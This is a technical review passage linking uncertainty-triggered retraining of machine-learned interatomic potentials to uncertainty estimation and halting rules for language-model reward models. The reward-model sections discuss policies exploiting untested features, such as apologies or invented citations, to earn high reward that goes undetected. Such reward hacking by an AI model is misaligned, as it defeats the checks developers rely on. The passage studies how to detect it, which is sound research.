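*Diffusion and Coalescence of Phosphorene Monovacancies Studied Using High-Dimensional Neural Network Potentials* describes a third option, used to simulate missing atoms in a single layer of phosphorus. When disagreement within a committee exceeds a threshold, the simulation stops using the potential and continues with forces from DFT. The configurations from this stretch become training data, and the simulation then resumes with the retrained networks.

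Developers who replace a reward model partway through policy training face much the same choice. The old and new models can score the same response differently, so the policy's rewards from before and after the replacement are not directly comparable.

### Two thresholds

The MLIP software uses two thresholds for γ. When γ exceeds the lower one, typically about 2, the software saves the configuration for labelling and lets the run continue. When γ reaches the upper one, about 10, the run stops. A single threshold just above γ = 1 would stop the run at the first slight novelty, often long before the forces became inaccurate. Novikov and colleagues say that errors between the two thresholds may be well above normal, but the simulation is still reliable enough to continue. Values of roughly 1.1 to 5 for the lower threshold and 3 to 20 for the upper one had worked for every system tried by then,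 though they advise users to run their own tests.

After a stop, the software picks a non-redundant subset of the saved configurations, runs DFT on it, retrains the potential and restarts the simulation. The cycle ends when a run finishes without reaching the upper threshold.

The gap between the thresholds also reduces the number of DFT calculations, as Hodapp and Shapeev (2020) explain in *In operando active learning of interatomic interaction during large-scale simulations*. Their program lets the run continue for a while after the first sign of extrapolation, to collect candidates further from the training data. It then moves the candidate with the highest grade into the training set and recalculates the grades of the others. Many of these grades fall, because the training set now extends further. The program repeats this until no remaining candidate has a grade above the lower threshold.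 A hundred successive frames from one excursion may therefore need only a few DFT calculations.

The molecular dynamics program GPUMD offers the same two controls through its *compute_extrapolation* command. In the documentation's example, the program calculates γ every 10 steps, saves structures with a γ of at least 5, and stops if γ exceeds 10, also saving the structure that triggered the stop. The default upper threshold is so high that the run never stops, so users have to set a lower value if they want it to halt. The potential used to calculate γ can differ from the one that moves the atoms, so one model can monitor a run that depends on another.

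Users must also decide when to stop training. In *Small-Cell-Based Fast Active Learning of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter rule than the MLIP software does. They ran 24 simulations of potassium in parallel, at four temperatures and six degrees of compression or stretching, and pooled the saved configurations after each round. They moved on only when all the runs finished with no configurations above the lower threshold.

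### Batch labelling and discarded frames

Batch schemes postpone all the decisions until the runs are over. The best-known program of this kind is DP-GEN, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *DP-GEN*. It repeats three steps: it explores with the current potential, labels some of the frames with DFT, and retrains. The program scores each frame by the atom whose force a committee disagrees about most:

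ε = maxᵢ √⟨|Fᵢ − ⟨Fᵢ⟩|²⟩

Here Fᵢ is the predicted force on atom i and the angle brackets are averages over the committee. DP-GEN then sorts the frames with a lower and an upper bound, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.05 and 0.20 electronvolts per ångström for copper:

| Disagreement ε (eV/Å) | Interpretation | What DP-GEN does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | The prediction is accurate enough | Leaves the frame unlabelled |
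| 0.05 to 0.20 | The frame is unfamiliar but plausible | Makes it a candidate for DFT |
| 0.20 or more | The frame is probably unphysical | Discards it |

In the copper project, each round consisted of hundreds or thousands of short simulations. The temperatures ranged from 50 kelvin to twice the melting point, and the pressures from 1 to 50,000 bar. If a round produced too many candidates, the program picked some at random, up to 300 for each type of bulk crystal. After 48 rounds it had examined 25 million configurations and labelled 7,646, or about one in 3,300.

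The procedure discards the frames on which the potentials disagree most. Zhang and colleagues explain that such frames often contain atoms that are too close together. They come mostly from the first few rounds, when a poor potential is driving the simulation, and an equilibrium run with a better potential would not reach them. *Deep Learning of Accurate Force Field of Ferroelectric HfO₂* (2020) adds a practical reason. DFT finds its answer by successive approximation, and on a badly distorted structure the approximations may never converge, leaving no usable label.

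Even a valid label can harm the potential by making it fit structures that no real simulation would reach. Chepkasov and colleagues warn that selecting for uncertainty alone tends to pick extreme or distorted configurations. They cite at least one case in which a potential trained on randomly chosen data did better.

A region whose frames are discarded can still be labeled later. Each round of labels reduces the disagreement just beyond the existing data, so frames that were above the upper bound can fall below it in a later round. However, an extreme but real event could stay above the bound and never get a label. The hafnium oxide work offers some protection because it counts training as complete only when every sampled configuration is below the lower bound, so a region that keeps producing extreme frames would keep the loop running.

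A separate plausibility check is more direct. In *Buffer Region Embedding for Hybrid Machine-Learned/Molecular-Mechanical Simulations in Complex Environments*, a committee first picks out uncertain frames. A fast, approximate quantum-mechanical calculation then removes any in which the force on an atom exceeds about 10 electronvolts per ångström. A very uncertain frame can therefore still get a label if it is physically reasonable.

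GPUMD thus saves a frame that crosses its upper limit, while DP-GEN discards one that crosses its own. The difference makes sense because GPUMD halts the run at the limit, so the saved frame is only slightly beyond it. DP-GEN sorts the frames after the run, which may have continued after the potential failed and produced thousands of meaningless frames, so it needs a way to exclude them.

Batch schemes let the software compare all the candidates before running any DFT calculations, and run those calculations in parallel with the simulations. In an on-the-fly loop, the simulation has to pause for each label.

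### The lithium tests

Podryabinkin and Shapeev tested whether halting on γ prevents failures. They simulated 128 lithium atoms at about the melting temperature and counted a run as failed once two atoms came within 1.5 ångströms of each other. They defined the failure time as the time by which half the runs had failed. By their estimate, a simulation with true DFT forces would take around 10 billion seconds of simulated time to fail, so errors in the potential caused practically every failure they saw.

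| Method | Failure time | Extra DFT calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed potential | about 15 ps | none |
| New data every 100 steps | about 150 ps | 1,500 |
| New data when γ exceeds the threshold | no failure in 0.5 μs | about 50 |

Podryabinkin and Shapeev simulated half a microsecond, more than 3,000 times as long as the fixed-interval method ran before failing, by running many copies of the system in parallel. Only five of the roughly 50 DFT calculations fell in the first 150 picoseconds, over which the fixed-interval method used 1,500.

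The fixed-interval method probably did so badly because dangerous arrangements are rare and brief. Most of its 1,500 calculations would have been on ordinary vibrations of the crystal, which the potential already predicted well.

The comparison was slightly uneven. Li, Kermode and De Vita had added data every 30 steps, at a much lower temperature, and Podryabinkin and Shapeev acknowledge that more frequent additions would have made the fixed-interval runs more reliable. But they also left out fixed-interval runs that failed within the first five picoseconds, which made that method look better. Neither choice seems enough to explain the gap. A more serious limitation is that the test covers one pure metal, in a simulation that keeps returning to similar arrangements of atoms.

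Another test suddenly raised the temperature from 450 to 900 kelvin. It used a potential that the loop had trained at 450 kelvin, with 100 crystalline configurations in its training set. The crystal melted after about 200 femtoseconds. Most of the new DFT calculations came during the next 100 femtoseconds, with only a few after that. The atomic positions alone triggered them, since the software had no information about the temperature.

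Podryabinkin and Shapeev measured the effect of the new data by fitting separate potentials to configurations selected at the different temperatures. The potential trained at 450 kelvin had a typical force error of 11.7 electronvolts per ångström on the liquid. Including liquid configurations in the training set reduced that error to 0.062, but raised the error on the crystal at 450 kelvin from 0.020 to 0.033.

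The potential probably lost accuracy on the crystal because it has only 100 adjustable coefficients for both phases. Of the 100 configurations in the final training set, 76 were fully or partly liquid. A more flexible potential might have lost less accuracy. A reward model could likewise become less accurate on ordinary responses if developers retrained it mostly on unusual ones, so they would need to check its accuracy on both.

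### FLARE and silver iodide

Silver iodide is a harder case than lithium because it contains two elements that behave very differently. Above 420 kelvin, the iodine atoms form a crystal while the silver ions move through it almost as freely as in a liquid. Vandermause and colleagues trained a FLARE potential for this phase during a single 15-picosecond simulation of 48 atoms, raising the temperature after 5 and 10 picoseconds. They set the threshold for a DFT calculation at twice the noise level, and each calculation added the surroundings of 10 atoms to the training set. The run needed 39 DFT calculations.

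Vandermause and colleagues then used the finished potential to simulate 10,976 atoms for a nanosecond at each of ten temperatures. The silver ions began to move much faster between 400 and 450 kelvin, in agreement with the measured transition at 420 kelvin. The energy barrier to their movement was 0.107 electronvolts, compared with 0.114 in earlier DFT-based simulations and 0.093 in experiments. Data from a small system was enough to simulate one more than 200 times as large because the potential depends only on each atom's near surroundings.

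The training run also shows that halting can come late. After the first temperature increase, at 5 picoseconds, the software did not halt for another DFT calculation until 6.1 picoseconds. Vandermause and colleagues attribute the delay partly to the threshold, which was twice the noise level rather than equal to it. The hotter system therefore ran for over a picosecond on a potential trained at the lower temperature. This apparently did little damage, but a higher threshold always reduces the number of DFT calculations by letting the simulation run longer on unverified predictions.

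FLARE's threshold can also change during a run, because the software re-estimates the noise level whenever it adds data. In another test, Vandermause and colleagues melted a small aluminium crystal by suddenly heating it, and the noise level and threshold both rose sharply. Some increase is reasonable because liquids are harder to model, and the higher threshold kept the total below 100 DFT calculations. But an uncertainty that would have triggered a calculation in the crystal could now fail to trigger one. If developers tied a reward model's halting threshold to its recent errors in the same way, the safeguard would become more lenient as the reward model got worse.

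### Labelling part of a large simulation

The loops described so far run DFT on the whole arrangement, which becomes impractical with thousands of atoms. Usually only a few atoms are in unfamiliar surroundings, and a per-atom grade shows which ones. The software can then cut out the region around them and label only that region.

Cutting out a piece of the simulation creates problems at its edges. Most DFT programs for materials treat the simulation box as if it repeated endlessly, so atoms at one edge interact with copies of the atoms at the opposite edge. Those atoms were not neighbours in the original simulation and may nearly overlap. Surrounding the piece with empty space avoids this but leaves broken bonds at its surface. In both cases, the potential would be trained on atomic arrangements that never occurred in the simulation.

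Hodapp and Shapeev solve the problem for crystals. They cut out 100 to 200 atoms and adjust their positions and the shape of the box so that the atoms at the edges have nearly the same neighbours as before. They tested the method in tungsten on a screw dislocation, a line along which the crystal planes are misaligned. Metals deform when such lines move. According to Chepkasov and colleagues, training sets of only 20 to 40 configurations were enough to calculate the stress that sets the dislocation in motion. The result was 2.29 gigapascals, within the 1.71 to 2.8 range from earlier DFT work.

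The adjustment depends on the regular lattice of a crystal, so it does not work for glasses or liquids. Kong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming the Size Limit of First Principles Molecular Dynamics Simulations*, use the detector to repair the edges. Their software cuts out a piece slightly larger than the unfamiliar region and tries many positions for the boundaries. It then holds the centre fixed and moves the outer atoms to reduce the potential's uncertainty about the piece. This leaves the unfamiliar atoms in familiar surroundings, so the new label mostly provides information about the unfamiliar atoms.

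Kong and colleagues used this method in a simulation of 1.02 million lithium atoms, which took four days on one graphics processor and 24 processor cores. They started with a potential trained on smaller lithium systems and expected few surprises, but the detector flagged atomic surroundings that had not appeared in any smaller run. Rare arrangements have more chances to occur in a larger system, so a potential that needed no new labels in a small simulation may still need them in a large one. Similarly, a reward model that passes a test on a thousand responses may still be given unfamiliar ones among a million.

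A simpler method may work as well. In *Extracting Atomic Environments for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Stimac, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of cutting pieces out of simulations of glassy silica, tantalum with dislocations and molten carbon. The simulations had 1,200 to 2,048 atoms, few enough to run DFT on the whole system, so they could check how closely the force on each piece's central atom matched its value in the full system.

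The best method cuts out a cube and uses a fast potential to find outer atoms with very large forces, a sign that they collide with atoms across the boundary. It deletes the atom with the largest force, recalculates the forces and repeats until none exceeds a limit. Its average error was 0.08 electronvolts per ångström, compared with 0.23 for the worst method, which heats the outer atoms to 4,000 kelvin so that they rearrange. Cutting out the cube without deleting any atoms gave results statistically indistinguishable from those of the best method.

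These results are consistent with the concern about edges, because the central atom is furthest from the edges and its force is least affected by them. A potential trained on every atom in the piece also learns from atoms at the boundary, and Kong and colleagues report that the unphysical surroundings of these boundary atoms make the potential considerably less accurate.

### Steering a run towards disagreement

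All these loops can only label configurations that the simulation visits. An ordinary run spends most of its time near energy minima and may never cross a barrier to a region where the potential is wrong. Chepkasov and colleagues describe a study by Kang and colleagues in which potentials for 112 materials had very small test errors, but rare events were still qualitatively wrong in about 9% of the materials. The potential for copper iodide, for example, had not learned that a certain defect forms spontaneously. A potential that wrongly makes such a state unstable also keeps the simulation away from it, so a detector may never flag the error.

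Uncertainty-driven dynamics deals with this by pushing the atoms towards arrangements on which a committee disagrees. Kulichenko, Barros and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-driven dynamics for active learning of interatomic potentials*, add an artificial term to the average energy that the committee predicts. Their formula simplifies to:

E_bias = A [exp(−ρ²/(2B²)) − 1]

Here ρ is the standard deviation of the committee's energy predictions divided by the square root of the number of atoms. When the members agree, ρ and the added energy are both zero. As they disagree more, the added energy falls towards −A. B sets how much disagreement this takes, with the added energy reaching −0.39A at ρ = B and −0.86A at ρ = 2B. Atoms move towards lower energy, so the extra term draws them into regions where the committee disagrees. The method adds almost no computing time because the committee already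 makes the necessary predictions at every step.

Kulichenko and colleagues first tested the method on glycine, the smallest amino acid. In each training round, they ran 16 simulations at 350 kelvin with a committee of eight networks. A simulation stopped when ρ reached a threshold or after 200 picoseconds, and its last or most uncertain structure was labeled with DFT. By about the 20th round, the ordinary simulations nearly always ran to the time limit. The simulations with the artificial term kept reaching the threshold until close to the end of training. These simulations also sampled a rotation within the molecule, behind a high energy barrier, that did not occur in the ordinary runs at the same temperature.

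Kulichenko and colleagues switched the term on only in the 15th round. Until then, ordinary simulations were still producing plenty of new structures, and the networks were so poorly trained that steering towards disagreement could have pushed the molecule into unphysical shapes. DP-GEN discards its most extreme frames for the same reason.

Heating is the usual way to make a simulation explore more widely, but it disturbs every part of the molecule. The second test compared heating with steering on acetylacetone, in which a hydrogen nucleus can jump between two oxygen atoms. The committee's training data contained no reactions that break bonds. In half a nanosecond at 350 kelvin, an ordinary simulation produced no jumps, while the steered one produced 90. An ordinary simulation at 620 kelvin produced 48, but its carbon–hydrogen bonds also varied more in length. In the steered simulation,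 these bonds behaved as they normally do at 350 kelvin.

On a test set of glycine structures near equilibrium, the potential trained with steered runs was slightly less accurate than the one trained with ordinary runs at 350 kelvin. It did better on the high-energy structures that the ordinary runs had rarely reached. Steering also requires users to choose A and B by trial and error for each system.

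For reward models, the equivalent would be to search for responses on which a committee of reward models disagrees, and have people judge them before policy training leads the policy to produce similar responses. This search would still miss any error that all the models share.

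## How a reward model can estimate its own uncertainty

Researchers can easily train five learned potentials because each is a fairly small network. A reward model usually has billions of parameters, so five of them need a lot of memory and computing time. Developers have therefore looked for ways to duplicate less of the model. Their options range from a committee of complete reward models to a single model with one extra matrix.

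### Committees of whole models and of parts

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, copied a pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new final layer with random weights, and trained every copy in full on human comparisons. Each copy also counted every comparison either twice or not at all, at random, so it learned from about half of the data. The committee's reward and uncertainty are the mean and standard deviation of the K members' scores:

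r(x, y) = (1/K) Σₖ rₖ(x, y)  and  u(x, y) = √[ Σₖ (rₖ(x, y) − r(x, y))² / (K − 1) ]

A small committee gives only a rough estimate of u. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of the variance at √(2/(K − 1)) for a committee of K members, or about 71% for five members. By the same formula, the error is still about 32% with 20 members.

Copies of one pretrained model are also prone to shared errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared reward models built on separately pretrained language models and found that two such models disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time. When one reward model chose a response, others from the same pretraining run tended to overrate it too. These experiments used older models, but Hahami and colleagues still listed shared failures as a weakness of committees in 2026. Few developers can afford to pretrain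 several language models just to get a more varied committee.

A committee can be much smaller if its members share one language model and differ only in the last step. The language model turns a prompt and response into an embedding z, a list of perhaps 2,000 numbers, and each member has its own small "head" that converts z into a score. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, put ten linear heads on a frozen two-billion-parameter model. The heads had 20,480 trainable weights in total, and the whole committee took up 9.34 gigabytes, compared with about 90 for ten separate models. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, found that three heads on a shared model limited overoptimisation about as well as three complete reward models did.

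Heads trained on the same data differ mainly because they start from different random weights. With ordinary gradient descent on a fixed embedding, each comparison moves a linear head's weights along the difference between the embeddings of the two responses. In directions where no two compared responses differ, every head keeps its starting weights. The heads therefore disagree about features that the comparisons never tested, which is where an estimate of epistemic uncertainty should be high. Long training can remove the heads' other differences, and regularisation that shrinks all weights towards zero can remove the useful disagreement as well.

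Ensembles of low-rank adapters (LoRA) are a compromise between ensembles of whole models and ensembles of heads. An adapter leaves a large weight matrix frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 4.2 million. Each adapter changes the embedding, so the ensemble members can differ in more than their final weights. The adapters take little memory, but the language model must run once for each adapter.

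Dropout at inference produces a committee from one trained network. The software switches off a random part of the embedding, computes the reward, and repeats this with other random parts. Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026), in *RewardUQ*, test a version in which the network is a policy trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best KL-penalised policy gives the reward that such a policy implies:

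r(x, y) = τ log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + τ log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice because it is a sum over all possible responses to the prompt. But it has the same value for each response, so it cancels when the software compares two of them.

### The Bayesian linear head

A Bayesian linear head gets its uncertainty from a formula instead of a committee. The reward is r = θᵀz, with a fixed embedding z and trainable weights θ. Before training, the method assumes that each weight is normally distributed around zero with variance 1/λ. Training finds the most probable weights, and the curvature of the loss at that point shows how tightly the comparisons constrain them:

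H = λI + Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ  and  u(x, y) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

The sum runs over the training pairs, with z⁺ for the preferred response and z⁻ for the rejected one. The weight w is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the choice. It falls from 0.25 when the two rewards are equal to about 0.045 when they differ by 3, because a predictable choice adds little information. Yang and colleagues set every w to 1 because developers would otherwise have to recompute the whole sum whenever θ changed.

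The formula measures how weakly the training data constrain a reward. Suppose we force the reward of one response to change by ε and adjust θ to damage the fit to the training data as little as possible. The loss then rises by approximately ε²/(2u²), so if u is large, we can change the reward with almost no increase in the loss. *A prediction rigidity formalism for low-cost uncertainties in trained neural networks* (2024) develops this idea for neural networks in general, and *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) describes its use with interatomic potentials. Materials scientists and reward-model developers have thus arrived at nearly the same estimator.

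The language model runs only once per response, and the only extra work is multiplying by a stored matrix. For an embedding of 2,048 numbers, that takes about four million multiplications, which is tiny compared with the language model's own computation.

An invented example with two features shows what H measures. The first feature is 1 if an answer is correct, and the second is 1 if it contains an apology. The training data are 100 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and all 200 answers contain an apology. Every difference z⁺ − z⁻ is then (1, 0). With λ = 1 and w = 1, H has 101 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The uncertainty about the value of correctness is √(1/101), or about 0.1. The uncertainty about the value of apologies is still 1, as it was before training, because the answers in a pair never differed in whether they apologized, so the data contain no evidence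 of whether people like apologies.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton et al., 2024) uses the same formula with a different matrix, M, which sums the embeddings of single responses instead of the differences between them. In the example, M gives an uncertainty of about 0.1 for apologies, because all 200 training responses contain one. M therefore measures whether similar responses appeared in the training data, not whether the comparisons determine their value, as H does. A policy could exploit a feature that is common in the training data but untested by any comparison, and the uncertainty computed from M would still be low.

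Zhang and colleagues tested their estimate during policy training, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and a 13-billion-parameter gold model. The uncertainty rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. A committee of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well, especially on a summarisation task. These were early Llama models, so the comparison between methods is dated. Both the uncertainty and the gap tend to grow during training, so the fact that they rose together does not show that the estimate can pick out the bad responses at any one step.

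### The Bayesian head and the extrapolation grade

The extrapolation grade γ and the uncertainty √(zᵀH⁻¹z) both measure where a feature vector lies relative to the training features. Both can be written with the coefficients C that express the vector as a combination of the selected training vectors, the rows of A. If those vectors are the only data and λ is left out, H = AᵀA, so:

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z) = √(C₁² + … + Cₘ²)  and  γ = max |Cⱼ|

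For a reward model, the rows of A would be differences between the embeddings of compared responses. If the comparisons leave some direction untested, as with the apologies, A has no inverse and γ is undefined. The Bayesian formula still works because λ keeps the uncertainty in that direction finite. However, someone has to choose λ, and the result depends on the scale of the features.

The choice of measure also depends on how noisy the labels are. Near-copies of a training example shrink u but barely affect γ, so γ suits DFT, whose labels are almost free of noise. Human choices are noisy, and a hundred similar comparisons determine a reward difference much better than one does, so u is the more natural measure for preference data. However, u has no built-in boundary like γ = 1, so developers have to find a threshold by experiment.

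A more serious difference is that a linear potential has fixed features, while a reward model learns its embedding, and training favors features that help predict the choices in the data. If invented citations never affected those choices, the embedding z may be almost the same for a response with real citations and one with invented ones. Both responses would then get almost the same high reward and low uncertainty, whether the uncertainty is estimated with γ, a Bayesian head or a hundred small heads, because all of these methods use only z.

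Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*, found this weakness in large potentials that learn their features. The last hidden layer of their network has 65 features, all computed from only 17 numbers. The surroundings of an atom with seven neighbours have 18 degrees of freedom, so different arrangements can have identical features. On held-out structures of a familiar kind, γ from this layer had a rank correlation of only 0.08 with the force error. They raised the correlation to 0.38 by using features from all layers and replacing γ with a distance that has the same quadratic form as the Bayesian uncertainty. A committee of three complete potentials reached 0.72.

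A good correlation with error was not enough either. One set of features in the same study predicted force errors slightly better than the set Lysogorskiy and colleagues chose, but it failed to flag stretched crystals for any of the six elements they tried. These features shrink towards zero as the neighbouring atoms move out of range, and zero lies well inside the range of the training data. A detector for reward models could likewise do well on ordinary errors but miss a whole class of exploits.

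Reward-model developers could also use features from earlier layers, which may retain distinctions that the last layer has lost. Zhang and colleagues mention intermediate layers as a possible improvement but did not test them. Committees of adapters or complete models also offer some protection, because each member has its own embedding and the members are less likely to lose the same information.

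### The undetermined constant

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. If we add a prompt-dependent offset s(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x, the predicted choices stay the same, so preference data cannot determine s(x). The offset doesn't change the best KL-penalised policy either, because it multiplies the weight of every response to x by the same factor.

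But it does affect a committee's spread. Suppose three reward models score two responses to the same prompt:

| | Response A | Response B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Model 3 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

All three models give a 73% chance that people prefer A, but the standard deviation of A's score is 3, which looks like strong disagreement. A halting rule based on this standard deviation would stop unnecessarily. Using the lowest score as a cautious estimate would also be a mistake here, because that score would always come from model 3 and the other two models would have no influence.

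Banerjee and colleagues measured the effect with their ten heads, which scored responses on a scale of 1 to 20. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, and computed the variance among the heads:

| Type of prompt | Variance of the preferred response's score | Variance of the difference between the two scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
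| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If the heads' errors on the two responses were independent, the variance of the difference would be about twice that of a single score. On reasoning prompts, it is about a fiftieth of the variance of a single score, so nearly all the heads' apparent disagreement about a single score comes from something the two responses share. The heads' random starting weights are a likely cause, because the features that describe the prompt are much the same for both responses, and training on differences hardly changes the weights on those features.

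The heads can still be wrong on reasoning, even though their variance there is small. If two solutions differ in a single wrong step and the shared model gives them nearly the same embedding, all ten heads will predict nearly the same difference between them, whatever the heads have learned.

Potentials have a similar freedom in how they divide the total energy among the atoms, so simulation researchers compare forces or total energies instead of per-atom energies. But DFT gives a value for the total energy, whereas a comparison never gives a value for a response's reward. A potential trained only on forces would be a closer match to a reward model, because adding a constant to the energy of every arrangement of the same atoms leaves the forces unchanged.

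### Centring rewards and estimating uncertainty on pairs

One remedy is to fix the constant during training. Yang and colleagues add a penalty proportional to (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))² for each training pair. They call this centring a crucial step that developers often overlook. If fitting the comparisons requires a difference of 2, the penalty pulls every committee member's two rewards towards +1 and −1.

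However, centring sets the zero point at the middle of each training pair, so a score of zero can mean a good response or a bad one, depending on the quality of the pair. The members may also place the zero point differently on new prompts, which would bring back part of the false disagreement.

The other remedy is to estimate uncertainty only for differences. For a committee, this means taking the standard deviation of rₖ(x, y) − rₖ(x, y′) over the members. For a Bayesian linear head, the formula becomes:

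u(x, y, y′) = √[(z − z′)ᵀH⁻¹(z − z′)]

Anything that adds the same amount to both rewards cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In the apology example, a correct and an incorrect answer that both apologise each have an uncertainty of about 1, but the uncertainty about the difference between their rewards is only 0.1.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, train a model that reads both responses together and predicts which one will be chosen. They argue that uncertainty is poorly defined for a model that scores one response at a time, since a wide spread may just mean that the ensemble members settled on different but equivalent solutions. Predicting a choice avoids this problem because it is ordinary classification, which has no free constant. Their uncertainty is √(1 + λφᵀΣφ), where φ is the pair's features and Σ plays the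 role of H⁻¹. They also limit how much some of the network's layers can stretch distances between inputs, as part of a method meant to make the uncertainty grow with distance from the training data. On two test sets, the model was less accurate on pairs with higher uncertainty. Xu and colleagues use the estimate to decide which pairs to send to a stronger judge.

Reading responses in pairs takes more computation than scoring them one at a time. Sixteen responses to a prompt form 120 pairs, and the model has to process each pair separately. Scoring the responses individually takes 16 runs, and the software can then calculate all the differences and their uncertainties from the stored embeddings.

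Comparing responses in pairs can also hide an exploit that has spread to all of the policy's responses. If every response contains an apology, the apologies cancel in each comparison and the uncertainty looks low. One solution is to compare each response with one from the starting policy. In the example, a correct answer with an apology differs from a correct answer without one by (0, 1), and the uncertainty of that difference is 1. Zhang and colleagues already include such reference responses in their training method, but they do so to keep the method from becoming too cautious.

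### The RewardUQ comparison

Most research groups had picked one estimator and tested only that. In February 2026, Yang and colleagues published *RewardUQ*, which compares four under the same conditions:

| Estimator | How it obtains the uncertainty | Largest base model |
|---|---|---|
| Small heads | Spread of 20 two-layer networks on a frozen embedding | 32 billion parameters |
| Low-rank adapters | Spread of 8 adapters, each with a linear head | 4 billion |
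| Dropout | Spread over 20 random masks | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | √(zᵀH⁻¹z) on a frozen embedding | 32 billion |

Yang and colleagues started from two families of language models. The Qwen 3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, are general-purpose. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, are Qwen 3 models already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. They trained the estimators on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and the data for Tulu 3 8B (273,000). They chose settings on UltraFeedback and reported results on RewardBench.

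Each estimator gives an interval r ± βu for the reward of a response, where β is a scaling factor. Yang and colleagues call a prediction confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and right, and the confident-false rate is the share on which it is confident and wrong. Their ranking score rewards the first and penalises the second:

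score = CT/(W + 0.2(1 − W)) − CF/((1 − W) + 0.2W)

W is the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, with or without confidence. A model with W = 0.8, CT = 0.5 and CF = 0.04 scores 0.48. If the same model were confident about every pair, CT would be 0.8 and CF 0.2, and the score would fall to 0.40. For halting, the confident-false rate (CF) matters more than CT, because confident errors would not stop the process.

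The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the small heads beat it on UltraFeedback. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of estimator. The two methods with frozen embeddings did much better on the Skywork models than on the general-purpose ones, where adapters and dropout outperformed them. This fits the concern about learned embeddings, because a method that cannot change the embedding depends on what it already contains. Yang and colleagues conclude that most earlier studies, which started from general-purpose models, could have done better with a different base model.

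Scores flattened as models grew, which Yang and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. Accuracy generally improved or levelled off with size, but the confident-false rate fell more slowly than the confident-true rate rose. A larger reward model may therefore make fewer mistakes without giving proportionally better warning of those that remain.

Calibration errors were mostly low, but they mean little without the confident-true rate. The average gap between predicted and observed preference probabilities was typically below 0.10. A second measure counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside the upper and lower limits that the intervals imply for each probability. This error was below 0.01 for the two model sizes examined most closely and typically below 0.04 elsewhere, though it rose sharply for small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. An estimator whose lower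 limit was always near 0 and upper limit always near 1 would get a nearly perfect result on this second measure, yet it would be useless.

The undetermined constant is also a problem for the overlap test. Suppose the rewards of the two apologising answers differ by 0.8. With β = 0.5, the value Yang and colleagues use for the Bayesian head, each interval extends about 0.5 in both directions. The intervals overlap, so the prediction counts as unconfident, even though the scaled uncertainty about the difference is only 0.05. Using intervals for differences could change the confident-true and confident-false rates, and perhaps the ranking of the methods.

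Yang and colleagues left out policy training so that its many settings would not obscure the quality of the estimates. The responses in RewardBench are fixed, and none came from a policy optimised against the reward model under test. An estimator with a low confident-false rate on them could still be confidently wrong about responses from such a policy.

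## Calibrating uncertainty and choosing the halting threshold

A detector can rank errors correctly and still get their size wrong. Suppose a potential makes force errors of 0.5, 1 and 2 electronvolts per ångström on three arrangements of atoms, and a committee estimates uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The order is right, but each uncertainty is five times too small, so a halting threshold of 1 would never stop the run. A second committee estimates 1.2 for all three, which is close to the average error, but no threshold can separate the worst arrangement from the other two.

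Choosing data after a run has finished requires only a correct ranking of frames by uncertainty, because the software can send the 300 most uncertain frames to DFT whatever their uncertainty values are. A halting rule is applied to each arrangement as it arrives, so it also requires a good estimate of the likely error at the threshold. Accuracy far above the threshold matters less, since the run stops whether the estimated error is 5 or 50.

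A model is well calibrated if its reported uncertainties match its actual errors, so its 90% intervals contain the true value about 90% of the time.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction corrects the size of an uncertainty with the help of held-out cases whose errors are known. Zaverkin, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-biased molecular dynamics for learning uniformly accurate interatomic potentials*, apply it to learned potentials as follows:

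1. Set aside n labelled cases and compute the potential's error e on each.
2. Compute the uncertainty u that the detector reports for each.
3. Divide the error by the uncertainty.
4. Sort the n ratios and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it s.
5. Multiply every new uncertainty by s.

The user chooses α, the acceptable risk that the rescaled uncertainty is smaller than the error. With 19 held-out cases and α = 0.1, the software takes the 18th smallest ratio. If that ratio is 4, an arrangement with a raw uncertainty of 0.3 has a rescaled uncertainty of 1.2, which would stop a run with a threshold of 1.

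The method works because the ratio for a new case of the same kind is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places among the 19 old ones. In 18 of those places it is no larger than s, so the rescaled uncertainty covers the error with a probability of at least 18/20, or 90%. This argument does not depend on the type of model or on how its errors are distributed.

A small sample can support only limited confidence. Five cases allow at most 5/6 confidence, or 83%, and a risk of one in a thousand requires at least 999 cases.

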